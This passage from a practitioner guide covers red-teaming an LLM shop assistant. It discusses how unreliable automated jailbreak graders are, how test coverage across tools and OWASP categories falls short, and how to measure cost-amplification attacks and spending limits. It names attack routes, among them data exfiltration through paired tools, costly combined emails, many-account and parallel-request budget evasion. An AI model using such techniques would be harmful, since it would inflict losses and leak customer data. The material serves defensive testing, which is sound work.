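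The same paper compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. The sample was difficult because the researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Judges would do better on a typical batch, which consists mostly of obvious refusals. But the result is still worrying, because testers need judges most for the doubtful replies.

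In a more representative comparison, *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight common graders to the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the grader and the model, while one researcher's hand labels gave 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. One grader rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable and another Llama-3, although the hand labels showed little difference. The second grader had counted dozens of refusals as successful attacks, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

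*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a similar reversal. A jailbreak's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. A company choosing the model with the lower rate would have picked Haiku using the first judge and Sonnet using the second.

Some of these disagreements are about definitions rather than errors. Wan and colleagues point out that one grader may count any reply that doesn't refuse as a success, while another counts only text that could plausibly cause harm. They advise researchers to state the criterion, check the grader against a small hand-labelled sample, and report its prompt, version and cutoff score. For one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 lowered the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

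Their data also suggest that a tester could save labour by running several different graders and reading only the disputed replies, plus the few that every grader flagged. All eight graders agreed on 928 of the replies, and the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes that the human found. One grader missed only three successes, so all eight can have rejected at most three. The tester would therefore have found at least 45 of the 48. That might not hold for other attacks, and the human labels came from one person, but the method is a reasonable way to divide limited time.

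Graders seem to do better when they have evidence of what happened during a run. *SynChain* (2026), which studies attacks on agents that operate computers, gave a model the evidence from each run and asked whether the attack had succeeded. In a blind check of 100 runs, the model agreed with human reviewers on 96, and all four errors were false alarms. The sample contained at most 96 real successes, so by the 3/*n* rule a miss rate of around 3% is still possible. For the shop, this is a reason to give any grader the ledger and the tool log as well as the assistant's reply, and to skip the grader where a program can check for a forbidden refund.

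### A test in every category

A test report can show a pass in all ten categories after very little testing. The shop's assistant has five main tools: refunds, order search, document search, parcel tracking and email replies. Its matrix of tools and categories therefore has 50 cells, and one test per category would fill at most ten of them. A single cell may also need several tests, since the untrusted text could arrive in an email, a review or a tool result.

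Even a full matrix would test each tool separately. The 2023 ChatGPT attack needed two plugins, one to read a private email and one to send it out. Five tools can form 20 ordered pairs. The tester doesn't have to test all 20, but should at least test each tool that reads private data together with each tool that can send data out.

The labels on ready-made tests can also mislead. Promptfoo's page uses the same jailbreak strategy under memory poisoning and unexpected code execution, so one technique can contribute to two passes. *Red Team Frameworks and Plugins*, an unofficial guide by a practitioner, lists hallucination tests as evidence about Training Data Poisoning. Models hallucinate even when nobody has poisoned their training data, so passing those tests would provide almost no evidence about poisoning. Giskard's "OWASP LLM 06" follows the 2025 numbering, so a manager who looked it up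 in the current list would think the shop had tested its spending limits.

OWASP cautions against reading too much into automated test results. A model may pass most of the tests but fail others that nobody ran, or it may fail because the tests were designed for a different kind of model. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* also warns buyers about superficial "jailbreak-only" testing. For example, a supplier could send the shop's assistant thousands of requests for dangerous recipes without ever testing the refund tool.

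For broader coverage, teams can use OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of requirements written to be testable. A company can report what share of these requirements it has verified, which is more informative than a share of the ten broad categories in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. But a general catalogue doesn't include details specific to one system, such as a shop keeping gift-card codes in the same database as its orders.

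The shop therefore also needs its own list of forbidden outcomes, starting with the most expensive. For each outcome, the team can record which tools and text sources it tested, how many times, with which model version, and how it judged the results. A manager can decide what to test next from an entry such as "customer's address sent to an outsider: tested through reviews and emails, 150 runs each, not tested through the courier's messages".

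## Testing endpoints that are expensive to run

An endpoint is an address where an application accepts requests, such as the shop's support mailbox. It is expensive to run if one request can trigger a lot of paid work. The request may include a long input, images or video, require a long output or heavy reasoning, or start an agent run with many model calls. Testers can issue a test refund without moving real money, but measuring the cost of expensive requests means sending some and paying for them.

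### Finding and ranking the endpoints

If the application logs token usage for every model call and gives each run an identifier, the tester can add up the cost of each request and group the results by endpoint. The most expensive requests matter more than the totals, because an endpoint that answers thousands of one-cent questions may top the monthly bill without being dangerous, while a rarely used one may have no limit at all.

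Logs only show what people have asked for so far. The tester should also search the code for every place that calls a model, including scheduled jobs, and work out the worst case from the settings:

worst case = most calls per request × (largest input × input price + largest output × output price)

Suppose the shop has four expensive endpoints, and its email assistant doesn't yet have any of the limits from the earlier sections.

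| Endpoint | Normal cost | Worst case | Who can reach it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | $0.17 | No limit | Anyone with an email address | The shop |
| Damage video check | $0.30 | $4 | Customers with an order | The shop |
| Quotation agent for hotels | $0.60 | $6 | Staff at 40 hotels | The hotel, per use |
| Catalogue writer | $44 | $160 | Six employees | The shop |

The email assistant comes first because anyone can reach it, the shop pays for each run, and nothing stops a long one. The catalogue writer costs far more per request, but the shop knows the six people who can start it. The quotation agent is easy to overlook because hotels pay for it. If hotels paid a flat monthly fee, the shop would bear the loss, as in the subscription services that Yu and colleagues studied.

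### Agreeing on a ceiling

The budget owner should agree in writing to a maximum cost for the test, say $100. The test program has to track its own spending and stop at that amount, because a provider's limit may take effect too late. Using a separate API key for the test makes it easy to distinguish its costs from those of real customers.

A separate key doesn't necessarily protect the live service, though. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that the company sets limits for a whole organisation, so a heavy test could leave the live assistant without capacity. Customers can divide their account into workspaces with lower limits, which would keep the test from using all the capacity.

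### Changing one thing at a time

The tester needs to know the normal cost before measuring an abnormal one. Suppose a week's logs contain 1,400 emails with a median cost of $0.17 and a 99th percentile of $0.42, so only one email in 100 cost more than that. A sample of 100 emails would be too small because its 99th percentile would depend on the one or two most expensive emails.

The tester then sends an ordinary email about one order, changes one thing at a time, and repeats each version five times. For each run, the tester records the tokens, tool calls, time and cost, and how long another customer waits for a reply. The table shows invented results at GPT-6 Astra's prices.

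| Change | Cost per email | Compared with normal | Another customer's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.17 | 1 | 8 seconds |
| 10 pages of text in the message | $0.32 | 1.9 | 8 seconds |
| 100-page attachment | $1.67 | 9.8 | 9 seconds |
| Request for a 4,000-token reply | $0.36 | 2.1 | 8 seconds |
| Puzzle that takes 6,000 tokens of reasoning | $0.46 | 2.7 | 8 seconds |
| Questions about 20 orders | $1.58 | 9.2 | 9 seconds |
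| 20 ordinary emails at once | $0.17 | 1 | 35 seconds |

The attachment is expensive because the model processes it in each of the three calls. Sending 20 emails at once makes other customers wait four times as long, though the cost per email stays the same.

Changing one thing at a time shows which limits are missing, but it can badly understate the worst case. On its own, the attachment adds $1.50, and the 20 orders add $1.40. An email with both costs $12.08, which is $11.90 more than normal, because the model rereads the 100 pages in each of 21 calls. The tester should try the most expensive changes together at least once.

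The amplification factor is the cost of a request under attack divided by the cost of the same task without the attack. The combined email has a factor of about 71 compared with the ordinary one, but the factor depends on what counts as the same task. A hotel with 20 open orders might send the same questions honestly, and its email would cost $1.58. Against that baseline, the attachment multiplies the cost by only 7.7. A report should therefore name the baseline and also give the costs in dollars.

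Yu and colleagues compared the median of the attacked runs with two baselines, the original task and runs that included the attacker's tool and prompt but had no updates pending. The second baseline separates the effect of endless updates from the overhead of adding the tool. Medians keep one odd run from distorting the measured increase, but they also hide rare, very expensive runs, so the tester should report the maximum too.

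The test can stop here, at a total cost of about $52. One email cost 29 times the 99th percentile and nothing interrupted it, which proves that the limit is missing. Sending 1,000 more would only confirm a $12,000 loss that the tester can already calculate.

An automated scan could easily miss this flaw. Tanner (2025), in *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM10*, writes that the security company StackHawk's scanner tests for unbounded consumption by checking for missing rate limits. With a limit of ten emails a minute, the shop could pass that check and still lose $120 a minute. Invicti reports that OWASP, in its 2026 entry, asks for controls that count tokens as well.

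### From measurements to limits

Suppose the assistant normally costs $30 on its quietest day and $60 on its busiest, and the owner is willing to lose $50 a day to an attack. The limit for the whole service follows from the quietest day, when an attacker could use the largest share of it:

daily limit = $30 + $50 = $80

This limit is above the $60 spent on the busiest day, so honest customers alone won't reach it. If the busiest day cost $100, the owner would have to accept either a larger loss or an occasional interruption.

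The other limits come from normal use, with some room to spare.

| Limit | Normal use | Chosen limit |
|---|---|---|
| One email | 99th percentile: $0.42 | $0.50 |
| One customer per day | 99th percentile: $0.70 | $1 |
| One hotel per day, all staff together | Busiest hotel: $3 | $5 |
| Whole service per day | $30 to $60 | $80 |

At 200 emails a day, the per-email limit would send at most two legitimate emails a day to an employee. That estimate holds only for the kind of work in the logs. If the shop later lets the assistant arrange exchanges, which take more steps, it should measure those separately. Zhang and colleagues found that a limit that suits short tasks can stop longer ones just before they finish.

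### Many accounts and parallel requests

An attacker who stays within the limit of $1 per customer can cause the full $50 loss by posing as 50 customers, since email addresses are free. The tester can check this by sending mail from 50 new addresses. To save money, the test copy can use limits 100 times smaller and a mock provider that returns fixed replies at a made-up price.

If the new addresses succeed, the shop could make all senders without an order share one daily budget. Suppose these senders never cost more than $6 on a normal day. A shared budget of $15 would leave $65 for known customers, enough for the busiest day. An attacker would then have to buy 50 kettles for about €1,950 to reach the larger budget with 50 accounts. The tester should also return a kettle and check whether the account still counts as a known customer. If it does, an attacker could get the €1,950 back and still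 use the larger budget.

Parallel requests can evade a limit even from one account. This test gives a customer a budget of five cents and sends 20 emails at the same moment, each of which costs one cent:

```
def test_parallel_emails_share_one_budget():
    provider = FakeProvider(cents_per_email=1)
    customer = new_customer(daily_budget_cents=5)
    send_at_once(customer, count=20, provider=provider)
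    assert provider.cents_charged <= 5
```

If the application checks the budget before calling the model but records the cost only after the model replies, all 20 emails can pass the check before any cost is recorded. The application can prevent this by reserving the maximum cost before each call, as with helper agents that run at the same time. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, and *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, both describe such reservations.

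Reservations work only if the estimate is high enough. The tester should compare reserved and billed amounts for inputs that are hard to estimate, such as images and text in several languages.

### Alerts, rate limits and spending limits

Providers offer three controls with similar names, and a team that confuses them may have no effective limit.

| Control | What it limits | What happens when usage reaches it |
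|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Requests or tokens per minute | Requests fail until capacity returns |
| Budget alert | Nothing | Someone gets an email, and requests continue |
| Hard spending limit | Money per month | Requests fail until the next month or until someone raises the limit |

Even a limit on tokens per minute can allow a large bill. On Anthropic's Start tier, Claude Fable 5.2 can process 500,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. At $8 and $40 per million, that costs $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Cached input adds to the bill but doesn't count towards the rate limit. The tier also caps spending at $500 a month, so an attacker running at the rate limit would use up the budget in about an hour and leave the shop without Claude until the first of the next month.

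OpenAI's *Spend limits* page describes alerts and hard limits, but the hard limits are monthly, as are Google Cloud's. The shop's own code therefore has to enforce the $80 daily limit. A monthly limit of about $2,500 at the provider would still cap the loss from a stolen key, but a thief could spend all of it in one day.

The label on a spending limit doesn't reliably show whether the limit stops requests. In May 2024, Willison welcomed a new monthly limit for OpenAI projects because the settings page said that requests above it "will be rejected". In a later forum thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a user reported that OpenAI's support had confirmed the limits only sent notifications, although the documentation said otherwise. OpenAI now offers both notification-only and enforced limits, and customers have to switch on enforcement. To check a limit, a tester can set it to $1 on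 a test project, try to spend $2, and record when the errors begin.

Even a hard spending limit usually takes effect late. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (2026) says that its project limits have a delay of about ten minutes and that users pay for anything they spend in the meantime. The likely overrun is the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. At ten of the $12.08 emails a minute, a ten-minute delay would add about $1,200.

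Billing reports can be slower still. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that Google enforces spend caps using quick estimates, while actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear. A tester who checks the bill an hour after the test may see nothing wrong. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes after every key had been deleted. Late reporting could explain the increase, but the article doesn't establish the cause.

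Restoring the service can also remove the protection. If someone manually lifts a Google Cloud limit after it has stopped requests, the limit won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount. An employee who lifts it to help waiting customers could expose the shop to the rest of the attack.

A spending limit can also block requests before it is reached. In September 2026, a user of Google's developer forum reported that requests had failed for about 15 hours with a message about the monthly cap, although the settings page showed ¥9,089 spent of a ¥20,000 limit. This is one person's account, but testers can easily check that requests still work at half the limit.

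### Cancelled requests, retries and helper agents

When a customer closes a chat window, the model may keep generating text. To check, the tester can start a long answer, disconnect after two seconds, and compare the token count in the provider's usage record with that of a completed answer. For an agent, the tester can also check the tool log, because the application may cancel the current model call and then start the next one. A spending limit on Google Cloud doesn't stop requests that are already running, and Google charges for them.

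Retries can multiply when both the provider's library and the shop's code make them. If the library tries each call three times and the shop's code tries the library three times, one failing step produces nine requests. The tester can make the stand-in provider return errors and count the requests it receives. The application should not retry after some errors. When an organisation reaches its spending cap, Anthropic returns the same general error type as for a rate limit, but every retry fails until access resumes. The application has to read the more specific error code to tell the two apart.

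Timeouts are harder to account for, because the provider may have completed and billed a call whose reply never arrived. *Agent libOS* releases a reservation if the work is known not to have started, and otherwise charges the maximum unless a better measurement is available. *Token Budgets* keeps the whole reservation after any failed call. This is simpler and never undercounts a call it reserved correctly, but a provider outage could use up an honest customer's one-dollar daily budget without producing any answers.

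*Concordat* (2026), a programming library for agents, keeps helper agents within the main agent's budget by deducting whatever each helper receives from the main agent's allowance. One early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a helper minus $5 would have raised the main agent's allowance by $5. That version also kept running after the dollar budget reached zero. The developers fixed both faults in the next version. Both make good test cases, so a tester should try negative amounts and exhaust the limits on tokens, tool calls and money one by one.

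### One customer using everyone's quota

A shared rate limit lets one user block the rest without spending much. To test for this, the tester sends as many requests as one account allows while a second account sends an ordinary email every minute. The shop passes if the second account still gets replies in roughly the normal time.

An employee may also use up the shop's allowance. If the shop ran its catalogue writer on Claude Fable 5.2 under the Start tier, 800 descriptions of 500 output tokens each would use the organisation's entire output allowance for four minutes, and customers' emails would fail or wait. Giving the catalogue writer a separate workspace with a lower limit would keep the assistant running. The catalogue would take longer, but nobody needs it urgently. The assistant should have its own workspace too, because Anthropic warns that a spending limit on the default workspace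 may not count or stop all of that workspace's usage.

OWASP's 2025 entry recommends that a system under heavy load keep some functions working instead of failing completely. The tester should check what customers receive once a limit takes effect. If a customer emails about a cracked kettle, a message saying that an employee will answer tomorrow is acceptable, but if the system loses the email, the tester should record that as a second finding.

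### Severity when the only loss is money

CVSS measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but not financial loss. If an attack runs up the shop's bill but exposes no data, changes none, and leaves the service running, it scores 0 on a strict reading of CVSS 3.1. A hard spending limit would reduce the shop's loss, but the same attack could then shut down the assistant, and the score could rise to 7.5.

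The report should state the loss in dollars. An attacker sending ten of the combined emails a minute would cost the shop about $7,200 an hour. The loss would reach about $58,000 overnight if nobody noticed for eight hours and the provider's limits didn't stop the attack sooner. With the new limits, the loss would be about $50 a day. The owner can compare these amounts with the shop's income, which general scores don't take into account.

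The report should also cover what the attack costs the attacker, who can carry it out, and how long the shop would take to notice. An attacker gains nothing directly from the shop's bill, so this kind of attack may be less likely than refund fraud. That is a reason to rank it below a refund flaw with the same possible loss, but not to ignore it, since a faulty retry loop can run up the same bill by accident.

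LLM06:2026 applies whether an attack only raises the bill or keeps customers from getting answers, but the ATLAS technique can differ. Cost Harvesting fits the first case, and Denial of ML Service, which OWASP's 2025 entry also links to, fits the second. If the higher bill triggers a spending limit that stops the service, the report should list both techniques and give the time or amount at which the service stops.
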